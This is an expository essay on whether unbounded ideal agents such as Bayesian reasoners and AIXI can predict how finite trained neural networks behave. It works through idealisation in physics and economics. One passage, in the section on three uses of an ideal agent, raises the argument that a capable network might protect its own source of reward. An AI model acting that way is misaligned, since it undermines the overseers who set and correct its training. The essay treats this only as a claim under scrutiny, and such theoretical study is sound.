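# Can agents with unlimited computing power serve as models of finite learned systems?

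## Unbounded agents and finite learned systems

An unbounded agent is a decision-maker that exists only as a mathematical definition and has no limit on its memory or on how much it can compute before acting. Much of decision theory, Bayesian philosophy and one branch of AI theory concerns agents of this kind. A finite learned system is a program of fixed size whose behaviour comes from training on data or reward. The main examples are the neural networks behind present-day chatbots and coding agents. There are many exact theorems about unbounded agents and much less theory about large neural networks, so people who want to know how a very capable AI system would behave often ask how an unbounded agent would behave. Some of them defend this by comparing unbounded agents to the frictionless planes of physics. Whether the approach is sound depends on how the two kinds of system differ.

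### Beliefs, evidence and choice

The ideal agent starts with beliefs that come in degrees, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls credences. The entry gives two rules that most Bayesians accept. The first is that credences must behave like probabilities, so none is negative and they sum to one across a complete set of mutually exclusive possibilities. A popular argument for this rule involves betting. Somebody with credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial should be willing to pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for one worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the buyer spends $105 and gets back $100 whether or not the claim is true.

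The other rule covers new evidence. The agent drops to zero every possibility that the evidence excludes and scales up the rest by a common factor until they sum to one again. Bayes' rule gives the result for a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

Suppose a walker thinks rain is 60% likely, then sees that a barometer is rising, which it does before 20% of rainy days and 60% of dry ones. The probability of rain with a rising barometer is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and the probability of a dry day with a rising barometer is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The new probability of rain is therefore 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.24), or one third.

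To choose actions from its beliefs, the agent needs utilities, numbers that measure how much it prefers each outcome. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, and the agent picks the act with the highest expected utility. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, carrying an umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. At a 60% chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than 5, so the agent should take it. With the barometer reading included, leaving it has an expected utility of about 6.7, so the agent should go without. The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If the three values were 4, 2 and 8, their order would be the same,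 but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4, even at the original 60% chance of rain.

The rules are far more demanding than the walker's simple arithmetic suggests. A logical truth holds in every possibility, so an agent that obeys the first rule has credence 1 in every logical truth, however long its shortest proof, and credence 0 in every logical falsehood. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. Oddly, such an agent can't learn anything by calculation, although finite reasoners spend much of their time doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Einstein in 1915. Astronomers had known for at least fifty years that Mercury's orbit shifted at an anomalous rate. Einstein worked out that general relativity entailed this rate, and his confidence in the theory rightly rose, although he had made no new observation. A logically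 omniscient agent would already have been certain of the entailment.

### The Solomonoff prior and AIXI

The two rules also don't determine the agent's prior, the set of credences it starts with. After a hundred black ravens and no exceptions, some consistent priors make the next raven more likely to be black, and others make it less likely. To learn about an arbitrary world, an agent needs a prior that covers everything it might meet.

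Ray Solomonoff, who took part in the 1956 workshop that launched AI as a field, proposed such a prior in the 1960s. Write the data as a string of bits, $x$, and take a universal computer $U$, meaning one that can run any program. In the notation of *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025), the prior probability of the string is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

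where $p$ is a program, $\ell(p)$ is its length in bits, and the condition under the sum admits every program whose output begins with $x$. This equals the chance that $U$ prints a string beginning with $x$ when coin flips supply its program. A particular 10-bit program comes up once in 1,024 tries and a particular 20-bit program about once in a million, so short explanations carry more weight, but every computable explanation carries some. To predict the next bit, the agent divides the probability of the longer string by the probability of the string so far, which is just Bayesian updating again.

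Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, report a strong guarantee for Solomonoff's predictor. If the data come from a computable probability distribution, and a predictor that knows this distribution makes $E$ errors, then Solomonoff's predictor makes at most $E$ errors plus a number on the order of $\sqrt{E}$.

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, turns this predictor into an agent that acts. In each cycle the agent outputs an action $a$, and the environment returns an observation $o$ and a numerical reward $r$. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits the choice of action in cycle $k$ on one line, which is easier to follow in two steps. Write $e$ for an observation and its reward together. The first step gives a weight to every complete history of actions and responses:

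$$W(a_{1:m},\, e_{1:m}) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $a_{1:m}$ stands for all the actions from cycle 1 to the last cycle of the agent's life, $m$, and $e_{1:m}$ for all the responses. Each $q$ is a program that might be running the world. The sum covers every $q$ that would answer those actions with exactly those responses, and each such program counts with weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, as in Solomonoff's prior. Programs that conflict with the history so far drop out of the sum. That is all the updating AIXI needs, because rescaling the surviving weights would multiply the score of every action by the same factor. The second step uses the weights to choose:

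$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} (r_k + \dots + r_m)\, W(a_{1:m},\, e_{1:m})$$

The bracket holds the total reward from the present cycle to the end of the agent's life. Each $\sum$ averages over what the environment might send back, and each max picks the best action at that point. The two alternate because the agent will have seen the earlier observations when it chooses later actions. The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the best action rather than its score. Applied to every possible history, the formula defines a policy, which is a rule for what the agent does after each history.

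AIXI is optimal in the sense that it has the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the prior. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that this does not give it the highest reward in every environment, and the weights depend on the choice of $U$.

No computer can run AIXI. The sum over $q$ must include every program that ever prints the required string, and no general procedure can determine whether a program that has printed nothing yet will print it later or run forever without printing it. Solomonoff's prior $M(x)$ can still be approximated from below. If we run all programs for longer and longer and add the weight of each one when its output matches $x$, the total rises towards $M(x)$, but we never know how far below it the total still is.

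Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI, under its usual definition with an infinite future, is not even limit computable, meaning that no ordinary program can give provisional answers that eventually settle on the right one. One obstacle is that two actions may have exactly equal value, and it is hard to find out whether they do, even though the agent could take either. Another is that the usual definition of value assumes the agent survives forever. The problem becomes limit computable if value is defined differently and the agent only has to find a policy within a small margin of the best. In 2012, Hutter described the finite-lifetime formula above as limit computable, but the bounds in the 2015 paper leave the exact version undecided.

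In practice, exact calculation becomes infeasible long before these questions of principle arise. Suppose a world has two buttons, and each press either turns on a light and gives a reward of 1, or does nothing and gives a reward of 0. The number of possible histories then quadruples with every cycle. Planning 10 cycles ahead means covering about a million histories, 20 cycles about 1.1 trillion, and 50 cycles about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A machine that checked a billion billion histories per second would need about 40,000 years to plan 50 cycles ahead.

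The number of hypotheses grows in the same way. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) constructs AIXI*tl*, a computable relative of AIXI. Hutter ranks it above every agent whose program is at most $l$ bits long and runs for at most $t$ steps per cycle. AIXI*tl*'s computation time per cycle is on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$, so each extra bit of permitted program length doubles that time.

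### What training produces

Engineers design a neural network without writing down its decision rule. They choose an architecture, which is an arrangement of simple arithmetic operations, and training sets the parameters, the numbers that determine what those operations compute. Large language models have billions of parameters.

In the first stage, pretraining, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each candidate for the next word or piece of a word. Its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that came next. The loss is 1 bit if that probability was one half, and about 6.6 bits if it was one in a hundred. Gradient descent then computes, for every parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. This process repeats over an enormous amount of text.

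A later stage trains the network with reward. The network produces an answer or a series of actions, a person or a program scores the result, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more probable. Genewein and colleagues similarly describe the current approach as combining large models, pretraining on prediction, some tuning by reinforcement learning, and simple ways of using extra computation when the model is in use.

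AIXI's formula contains the reward, and AIXI chooses each action to maximise the expected sum of rewards. In a trained network, by contrast, the score determines how the parameters change during training. The trained network contains whatever computation those changes produced, which may or may not include a representation of reward.

After training, a model's parameters usually stay fixed, and it does a bounded amount of computation for each token of output, however hard the question is. It can get more computation by writing out intermediate reasoning before its answer, up to some limit on length or budget. Even with very generous limits, it would still differ from AIXI, because gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find the best program that fits the architecture. Genewein and colleagues listed continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning among the weaknesses of models as of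 mid-2026.

### Which limits the ideal drops

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to explain what AIXI leaves out. AIXI is a model of Alexei, who is playing a video game. He observes the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and has a mind large enough to hold every game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to affect. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store a full model of it. She is also made of the same stuff as everything around her, which means that she can reason about herself and change herself, and that things can go wrong inside her.

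AIXI has no limits on computation or memory. It considers every program and every future before it acts, and it keeps its entire history of interaction. It also leaves out the agent's place in the world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) states that, in AIXI's model, nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite the agent's policy. AIXI cannot represent itself as part of the world, because all its hypotheses are computable and it is not. For the same reason, it has no hypothesis that contains a second AIXI. A deployed network, by contrast, runs on hardware in the world, where people can copy, retrain or switch off the network and where many other copies of it often exist.

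These omissions do not have to go together, since an agent can be part of its world and still have unbounded computing power. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI agents, built a version called reflective AIXI. They let its hypotheses consult an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what machines with access to it would output. This puts the agent on the same level of computability as its environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also starts from Hutter's framework and defines an agent embedded in its world. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of reflective AIXI but call its unbounded computing power a serious limitation.

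Even with unlimited computing power, AIXI begins without knowing which program produces its environment. It has to find out by acting and observing, so it explores and makes mistakes that a better-informed agent would avoid. Hutter noted in 2003 that unlimited computing power makes chess trivial but not driving a car. The rules of chess specify the whole game in advance, but no set of rules specifies everything that can happen on the road. AIXI does always know what a given program would do, whereas a finite system is ignorant both of the world and of much that follows from the information it already has.

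### Three uses of an ideal agent

People use ideal agents to reason about real systems for at least three purposes: to clarify a concept, to set a standard, and to predict behaviour. An ideal agent can serve one of these purposes well and another badly.

In a 2003 paper, Hutter argued that the AI problem had never been well defined and suggested AIXI as a mathematical definition of it. Arbital's *AIXI*, a page on a wiki about AI alignment, calls the agent the "perfect rolling sphere" of its field, unrealistic but necessary for understanding more complicated cases. If the aim is to clarify the problem, it hardly matters that nobody can build AIXI, because the definition succeeds if it captures what people meant by acting well in an unknown world.

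AIXI is meant to be a standard for measuring other agents. Wyeth and Hutter describe it as intended to be a formal "gold standard" for general AI, and Genewein and colleagues use it as an upper bound on machine intelligence. A standard need not be attainable, although Leike and Hutter hold that an ideal which no program can even approximate would be useless as a guide to research. Jennifer Carr, in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, distinguishes descriptive idealisation, the simplifying assumptions of a model, from normative idealisation, a picture of perfect rationality, and she warns that getting closer to the perfect case may not always be an improvement. If so, knowing the ideal is not enough for a finite reasoner to work out which change to make next.

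Prediction is a separate matter. Classical economists often used expected utility to describe how people decide, or at least to predict their choices regardless of how they make them. In many real situations the predictions are wrong. As the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on rational choice observes, that does not settle whether people *should* maximise expected utility. Equally, a correct standard may still poorly predict the choices of people who fall short of it.

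The dispute over finite learned systems is mainly about whether unbounded agents can be used to predict what those systems will do. Someone may argue that a sufficiently capable network will make consistent choices, or protect its source of reward, because an unbounded agent would. They need a reason to think that this behaviour stays roughly the same when the agent has limited computation and memory, when it is part of the world it acts on, and when gradient descent rather than a definition has determined what it does.

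## What makes a frictionless model legitimate

Physicists get good predictions from models with frictionless planes, perfectly spherical planets and bodies falling through empty space. People who compare AIXI to a perfect rolling sphere appeal to this success. But in the cases that work, there is a reason why the omission makes little difference to the result, and in the best cases a short calculation shows how much.

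### A body falling through air

Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, uses the example of a body that falls from rest through a medium that resists it weakly. Gravity accelerates the body at a rate $g$, and the resistance grows in proportion to its speed, with a friction coefficient $k$. After a time $t$ its speed is

$$v(t) = \frac{g}{k}\left(1 - e^{-kt}\right) = gt - \frac{gkt^2}{2} + \frac{gk^2t^3}{6} - \dots$$

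Without friction the speed would be $gt$, the first term of the series. With $g = 9.8$ metres per second squared and $k = 0.1$ per second, the two formulas compare as follows.

| Time (s) | Exact speed (m/s) | Frictionless speed (m/s) | Error of the frictionless model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.3 | 9.8 | 5% too high |
| 5 | 38.6 | 49 | 27% too high |
| 20 | 84.7 | 196 | 131% too high |

The friction coefficient $k$ is the same in every row. The ratio of the frictionless speed to the exact one is $kt/(1 - e^{-kt})$, so the relative error depends only on the product of $k$ and $t$. We can't say whether a coefficient of 0.1 per second, or equivalently 6 per minute, is small without knowing how long the fall lasts. With a coefficient a hundred times smaller, the error is only 1% after 20 seconds, but it is 131% again after 2,000 seconds.

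Some of the frictionless model's predictions are wrong for any coefficient $k$ above zero, however small. In the model, a falling body accelerates forever, but the real body approaches a top speed of $g/k$, here 98 metres per second.

Nguyen and Frigg (2020), in *Unlocking Limits*, make a similar comparison for a skier on a slope of angle $\theta$. Without friction, she travels $\tfrac{1}{2}gt^2\sin\theta$ in time $t$. If friction is proportional to the force that presses her onto the slope, with coefficient $\mu$, she travels $\tfrac{1}{2}gt^2(\sin\theta - \mu\cos\theta)$. The frictionless model therefore overestimates her distance by $\tfrac{1}{2}gt^2\mu\cos\theta$. On a 35° slope with $\mu = 0.05$, that is 1.8 metres after three seconds and 7.2 metres after six. Somebody who knows this can use the frictionless model to place the skier within a known margin, which widens as friction increases,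 without claiming that friction is negligible.

Real slopes are bumpy, skiers are not rectangular blocks, and there may be forces that nobody has thought of. Nobody can write down the skier's true formula, so we can't prove that the frictionless formula is its limit. Nguyen and Frigg hold that physicists assume it is, and that their long success in mechanics gives the assumption some support without proving it. The assumption is sometimes false. Henri Poincaré found that when three bodies attract one another, arbitrarily close starting positions can still lead to orbits that diverge. A model with nearly the right starting positions then gives nearly the right orbits only for a finite time.

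### When the limit is missing or misleading

The formula $gt$ can be read as an inexact description of the real body, which Norton calls an approximation. It can also be read as an exact description of a fictional body that falls in a vacuum, some of whose properties roughly match those of the real one. Norton calls this fictional body an idealisation. The distinction matters because the fictional body has many other properties, and some of them may not match at all. In Norton's example, a clay brick is a good stand-in for a wooden block if we want to know how blocks stack, but a bad one if we want to know how they float.

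We can always turn an idealisation into an approximation by keeping the description and dropping the fictional system. The reverse doesn't always work, and Norton uses three solids to show why.

Lengthening a sphere of radius 1 gives a capsule, a cylinder of length $a$ with a half-sphere at each end. Its ratio of surface area to volume is $(2\pi a + 4\pi)/(\pi a + 4\pi/3)$. This is 2.12 when $a$ is 10 and 2.01 when $a$ is 100, and it tends to 2 as $a$ grows. An infinitely long cylinder of radius 1 also has a ratio of 2, so it is a good idealisation of a very long capsule.

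If the sphere instead grows equally in all directions, its ratio of surface area to volume is $3/r$, where $r$ is the radius, and this tends to zero. But no infinite sphere has a ratio of zero, because all the points of a sphere lie at the same distance from its centre and no point in space is infinitely far from another. Zero is still a good approximation for a huge sphere, although it isn't a property of any ideal object.

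The troublesome case is a sphere stretched in one direction into a longer and longer ellipsoid. The limit of these shapes is again the infinite cylinder of radius 1, whose ratio is 2, but the ellipsoids' ratio tends to $3\pi/4$, or about 2.36. The cylinder's ratio stays about 15% too low however long the ellipsoid gets. A capsule's rounded ends become a tiny share of the whole as it grows, but an ellipsoid tapers along its entire length, so the taper never becomes negligible.

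The same cylinder is therefore a good ideal for capsules but a misleading one for ellipsoids, at least for this property. Studying the cylinder alone would not reveal this, because the difference depends on how the finite shapes approach it.

Nguyen and Frigg give the example of a staircase that rises one metre over a horizontal distance of one metre. It needs two metres of carpet whether it has four steps or four million. With infinitely many steps it would be a smooth slope, which needs only $\sqrt{2}$ metres, about 1.41. Someone who treated a staircase with four million steps as a slope would therefore buy 29% too little carpet.

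Norton is mainly interested in physicists who model a gas or a crystal as if it had infinitely many particles. Such an ideal system can behave strangely. If a finite chain of masses joined by springs is at rest, it stays at rest and its energy stays constant. In an infinite chain, the equations also allow the masses to start moving spontaneously, with no cause and no source of energy. When physicists meet such behaviour, they add conditions to the infinite system until it behaves like the finite ones. Norton concludes that when the finite and infinite systems conflict, the finite ones take precedence. He argues that even a well-behaved infinite system gives us nothing we didn't already have from the way the properties of the finite systems approach their limit.

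Strevens, in *The Structure of Asymptotic Idealization*, thinks this undervalues some models. Biologists often explain evolution with models that leave out chance, and some justify this by supposing that the population is infinite. But proportions in an infinite population aren't well defined. If it has infinitely many members of types A and B, we can line them up alternately, so that half are A, or put two As before every B, so that two thirds are. The finite models, however, converge as the population grows. Suppose that type A should make up 60% of the next generation on average and that each member is an independent draw. The actual share will typically differ from 60% by about 15 percentage points in a population of 10, and by about 1.5 points in a population of 1,000. Strevens argues that what these models converge to is a genuine model, which explains real events even though no infinite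 population underlies it. Norton would call it an approximation. For prediction, it matters little who is right, since both derive the chance-free result from finite populations.

### Friedman's defence of unrealistic assumptions

Economists also have a frictionless model, the firm that knows all its costs and the demand for its products and always picks the most profitable course. In the 1940s, critics objected that businessmen don't make such calculations, citing surveys in which businessmen said so. Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, replied that this was largely beside the point, because economists should judge a theory by its predictions about the phenomena it is meant to explain, and the realism of its assumptions is not a separate test.

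Friedman also uses the example of falling bodies. The vacuum formula assumes zero air pressure, and the pressure at sea level is about 15 pounds per square inch. The formula is still accurate enough for a compact ball dropped from a roof, but not for a feather. It also fails noticeably for a ball dropped from 30,000 feet, although the air is much thinner there. Comparing the air pressure with zero doesn't show whether the formula will work in any of these cases, and Friedman concludes that the only way to find out is to test it.

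Friedman's best-known example is an expert billiard player. We could predict his shots very well by supposing that he knows the mathematics of colliding balls and calculates instantly. He doesn't, but he wouldn't be an expert if he couldn't get about the same results. Friedman makes a similar argument about firms. Whatever actually drives their decisions, even habit or chance, the firms that happen to act as a profit-maximiser would will prosper and grow, and the others will tend to lose resources. This is probably the strongest form of the defence, because it explains why a real system might match the ideal without working like it. But it applies only as far as selection has actually operated, so an expert billiard player may still play badly on a table of another shape.

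Friedman thought the same firms could need different idealizations for different questions. He expected that treating cigarette companies as perfect competitors, all selling an identical product, would predict fairly well how a higher cigarette tax affects retail prices. The same assumption would have failed during the Second World War, when the government controlled cigarette prices while costs presumably rose. Perfect competitors would have produced fewer cigarettes, but output rose substantially. Friedman's explanation was that each company wanted to protect its market share and its brand. The model of perfect competition leaves out brands, which matter little to how an industry passes on a tax but a great deal to how companies behave when they can't raise prices.

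Friedman therefore counted the conditions under which a formula works as part of the hypothesis. This is sensible, but it leaves open how to know in advance whether a new case meets those conditions. He admits that explicit rules can settle only part of that question and that the rest requires trained judgement.

His essay also claims that the most significant theories tend to have the most unrealistic assumptions. Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, points out that this can't be right as a general rule. If unrealism were a merit in itself, physicists could improve their theory of falling bodies by assuming that air pressure is infinite, and economists could improve theirs by assuming that firms try to maximise their losses. Mäki suggests reading an unrealistic assumption as a claim that some factor is negligible for a certain purpose. Such a claim is about the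 world and can be false. Economists can ignore the colour of businessmen's eyes but not their costs, because costs affect what businessmen do.

### Simon's continuity principle and Hausman's used car

Herbert Simon, known for the idea of bounded rationality, replied to Friedman in *Testability and Approximation* (Simon, 1963). He divides the theory of the firm into three claims: businessmen want to maximise profits, they can and do make the necessary calculations, and market prices and quantities end up at the levels that maximise profits. As Simon understands him, Friedman holds that the first two claims may be false as long as the third is true.

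Simon objects that nobody has observed whether the third claim, the one about markets, is true. To check it, an economist would have to work out the most profitable position for a firm, and economists are no better at this than the firms are. The argument from survival has the same weakness, because we can't tell which of the surviving firms are maximising. If we believe the claim about markets, it must be because it follows from true claims about the people in them. But there was already plenty of evidence that the claim about calculation was false. Simon wanted economists to find out how businessmen decide and base a new theory of markets on what they found.

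Simon thinks Galileo did not make Friedman's mistake when he studied motion in a vacuum, because real conditions are sometimes close enough to a vacuum to make it worth studying. Under his general rule, the principle of continuity of approximation, conclusions drawn from the assumptions of an ideal type will be approximately correct if real conditions come sufficiently close to those assumptions. Simon therefore considers unrealistic premises a "necessary evil" that scientists put up with because their own capacity to compute is finite.

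The principle is best understood as a condition that good models meet, since not every model meets it. It holds for the falling body at any fixed time, because the error shrinks towards zero as the friction coefficient does. It fails for the ellipsoid, whose ratio never approaches the cylinder's, and for orbits in the distant future of a chaotic system. Anyone who relies on the principle has to show that it holds for the property they are predicting, and say how close is close enough. Simon complained that statistics had no good method for this, because significance tests check whether a deviation is likely to be chance, while a scientist with an ideal model wants to know whether the deviation is too big to tolerate.

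In *Why Look Under the Hood?* (Hausman, 1992), the philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman tries to explain why Friedman's argument still persuades so many economists. He grants for the sake of argument that a good theory is one that correctly predicts the phenomena it is meant for. He denies that those predictions are therefore the only test of the theory, or that its assumptions are irrelevant, though he sees why this seems to follow. Similarly, a good used car is one that drives safely, economically and comfortably, but that doesn't make a road test the only test of the car or make what is under the hood irrelevant.

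Hausman compares judging a theory to judging a car. A road test covers only a small sample of what the car will have to do. If we could check its performance for its whole future, we would have no reason to open the hood. Since we can't, a mechanic's inspection is useful, especially when the car has broken down or we want to use it in new conditions. Likewise, we need theories most where we don't yet know whether their predictions are right, so it makes sense to examine their parts. Hausman also compares theories to computer programs. This comparison is even closer to the subject of unbounded agents and the programs they are meant to model. If a program works in a few instances, there is still good reason to study its algorithm and code.

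Hausman accepts false assumptions that don't matter for a model's intended use. A broken air conditioner makes no difference to a car in Alaska, and the false assumption that goods are infinitely divisible does no harm in a theory of grain markets. He also thinks inspecting the assumptions is less important when a model has a long record of good performance. Friedman's example of wartime cigarettes supports Hausman's case for inspection. Economists who knew only that the competitive model had worked for taxes would have had no warning that it would fail in wartime, but they could have expected trouble if they had looked at how the companies guarded their brands. Friedman himself thought economists would have foreseen the failure.

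### Whether an idealisation must be reversible

One way to look under the hood is to put the omitted features back and see whether the result survives. Philosophers call this de-idealisation and usually trace the idea to a 1985 paper by Ernan McMullin. The standard example is the ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, which relates the pressure $P$, volume $V$ and temperature $T$ of $n$ moles of gas, with $R$ a constant. The law treats molecules as points that neither take up space nor attract one another. Van der Waals's equation restores both features:

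$$\left(P + \frac{an^2}{V^2}\right)(V - nb) = nRT$$

Here $a$ measures the attraction between the molecules and $b$ the space they occupy. If both are zero, the equation reduces to the ideal law. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in 25 litres, the ideal law gives a pressure about 0.4% higher than van der Waals's equation does. When the same gas is squeezed into half a litre, the difference grows to about 25%, although, as with the falling body, the constants of the gas haven't changed.

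Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, use examples from economics to argue that scientists can seldom reverse an idealization just by putting the omitted factors back. These factors may be very numerous and may depend on one another in complicated ways, so that adding them changes what was already in the model. The modeller then has to do creative work, and the result is in effect a new model.

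Rice (2019), in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, has a more basic objection, which is that many of the best models in science can't be divided into accurate parts that explain the outcome and false parts that distort only what is irrelevant. Many defences of idealisation assume that models can be divided this way. The philosophers Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober, for instance, call an idealisation harmless if correcting it would make little difference to the predicted value. Rice argues that the false assumptions in many of the best models let scientists apply some mathematical technique, and together distort nearly everything, including the important causes, so there is no separate false part to remove and test. Rice still thinks that such a model can explain, provided that changes in certain key features affect the outcome in the model much as they do in the world.

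We can't replace unlimited computation in AIXI and leave the rest alone, because the prior over all programs and the search through all futures both depend on it. If a model were legitimate only when somebody could reverse all its idealisations and arrive at a full description of the real system, AIXI would fail, but so would nearly every model in physics.

Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, argue that it is enough to show that a model comes close, in the respects that matter, to a more realistic one, which may itself be idealised. They reject the requirement to return to a full description, since nobody has ever had a full description of anything. For example, van der Waals's equation is a good check on the ideal gas law even though it still treats molecules as featureless hard spheres.

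They describe other checks for models with no convenient constants to adjust. One is to compare the model with others that rest on different assumptions. The first exact models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and physicists long suspected that this assumption produced the models' singularities, where gravity becomes infinitely strong. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking then proved that singularities arise under much more general conditions, without the symmetry.

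Another way to judge an idealized model is to see whether its errors shrink as it is refined. Newton's theory at first seemed to account for only half of the observed rotation of the moon's orbit. Alexis Clairaut then carried the calculation one step further and accounted for the other half. Niels Bohr's model of the atom initially matched a measured constant of the hydrogen spectrum to three figures, but other discrepancies survived many rounds of improvement, and physicists gave it up.

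Luo and Chua's standard is lenient about what counts as a check, but a single successful prediction doesn't meet it. The model's errors have to shrink as people refine it, and this has to happen in a range of settings. That seems a fair demand of a model of a large neural network, since nobody fully understands such networks.

### Four questions for an ideal agent

One test of a frictionless model is whether the limit it describes exists. We could increase an agent's computing power by giving a program more time, allowing longer programs, or training larger networks, and these sequences might lead to different behaviour or to no stable behaviour at all. The increasing sums that approximate Solomonoff's prior do have a limit, but we would need a separate proof that larger and larger networks trained by gradient descent also approach one.

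Even if there is a limit, whether systems near it behave in nearly the same way can depend on what we want to predict. In the umbrella example, with its original utilities, taking the umbrella and leaving it have equal expected utility at a 50% chance of rain. The ideal agent leaves the umbrella at home at 49% and takes it at 51%. An agent whose estimate is off by two percentage points can therefore choose the opposite action, although it loses only 0.1 in expected utility. Simon's principle holds here for how well the agent does, but not for which action it takes. So an argument that a capable system will score almost as well as the ideal agent is not, by itself, evidence that it will do the same things.

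A formula gives the error in treating a skier as frictionless, but nobody can estimate the error in using Solomonoff's prior to model a finite system. A limit can therefore exist and still give no guidance about any particular finite system. Where theory provides no bound, people have to measure the gap between the model and the real system and see whether it closes, as astronomers did with the moon.

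Finally, the omitted factor must be small for the prediction being made. Without a shortcut, the machine described earlier would need about 40,000 years to plan 50 cycles ahead in the world with two buttons, two weeks to plan 40, and only about a second to plan 30. Its limits are negligible for the short plan but decisive for the long one, just as the same air resistance was negligible after one second but decisive after twenty. A system's computing power must therefore be large compared with what the problem requires, not just large in absolute terms.

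Some of the features AIXI leaves out aren't quantities. Strevens noticed this about chance in evolution: a model of inheritance has no single number for chance that a biologist could set to zero, so he had to find another quantity, population size, which reduces the effects of chance as it increases. Nobody has found such a quantity for being part of the world or for having acquired one's behaviour through training. More computing power doesn't make a network any less a product of its training. Someone who predicts a network's behaviour from AIXI has to show by some other argument, or by experiment, that the behaviour doesn't depend on these features.

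## The case for starting with unlimited computing power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, who became its director in 2015, did the most to bring unbounded agents into AI safety. They argued that anyone who can't solve a problem with unlimited computing power doesn't yet understand it, and their case did not rest mainly on real systems behaving like unbounded agents. Yudkowsky was making this point about understanding when he wrote on Arbital that AIXI was like a perfect rolling sphere.

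He calls the method *Unbounded analysis*, which is also the title of his main essay on it. It means working out what a program would do if it had far more computing power than the physical world could supply. He distinguishes this from other simplifications that often come with it, such as assuming that an agent knows its environment perfectly, or that it stands outside the world and acts on it only through a fixed channel. He calls these other simplifications "unrealism" and defends them more cautiously.

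### From Poe to Deep Blue

Both men rely on the history of computer chess. In 1769, Baron Kempelen built the Automaton Chess-Player, a figure seated behind a large box, and a showman named Maelzel later toured with it. In *Maelzel's Chess-Player* (1836), Poe correctly argued that a person must be hiding inside, but he also tried to prove that no machine could play chess. He knew about Charles Babbage's calculating machine and accepted that gears could do arithmetic, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before. In chess, Poe wrote, no move follows necessarily from any other. Even if gears could determine the machine's own moves, he argued, its opponent's free choices would keep interrupting them.

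*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) describes a procedure for choosing a move. The machine lists every legal move, every reply to each move, every answer to each reply, and so on until the game ends. Every line of play does end, because fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move make a draw. The machine then works backwards from the final results, assuming that each player always picks their best move, to find the value of each move it could make now. The opponent's free will doesn't matter, because the machine has worked out an answer to every reply.

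Shannon also calculated why nobody could use this procedure. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves each gives about 10¹²⁰. A machine that examined a million lines of play per second would need about 3 × 10¹⁰⁶ years to choose its first move. (Shannon wrote "over 10⁹⁰ years", which is true but a considerable understatement.)

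He therefore gave up on perfect play and asked how a machine could play well. His answer was to stop the search after a few moves and estimate how good the resulting position is. A crude estimate counts 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small corrections for things like weak pawns. If White looks two moves ahead for each side, the value of the position is

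$$\max_{M_1}\,\min_{M_2}\,\max_{M_3}\,\min_{M_4}\, f(P)$$

where $M_1$ and $M_3$ are White's moves, $M_2$ and $M_4$ are Black's, $P$ is the position they lead to and $f$ is the estimate. If the search continued to the end of the game and $f$ gave the actual result, the same procedure would play perfectly. AIXI's choice of action has a similar form, except that it averages over what the environment might do where Shannon's machine assumes the worst.

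IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 47 years later. Its designers needed further ideas, including alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that can't affect the choice of move. Yudkowsky grants that a practical solution may come decades after an unbounded one. But Poe had no idea what kind of work a chess machine would have to do, so Shannon's outline would have helped him more than Deep Blue's code.

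Shannon mentions a machine that Torres y Quevedo built in 1914, which could play a king and rook against a lone king and force checkmate whatever its opponent did. It followed explicit rules for that one ending and had no general solution to chess, but it would already have answered Poe's argument about the opponent's free will as well as Shannon's paper did. Yudkowsky allows that Poe might have discovered search himself if he had tried to build gears to distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, though he thinks working on a whiteboard could have been quicker. He gives most of the credit for Shannon's advantage to the theory of computation that Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and others had developed since Poe's time.

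Any program that runs on a real computer would also run on one with unlimited computing power, so a practical solution to a problem would also work there. If nobody can write a program that would solve the problem even with unlimited computing power, nobody can write a practical one either.

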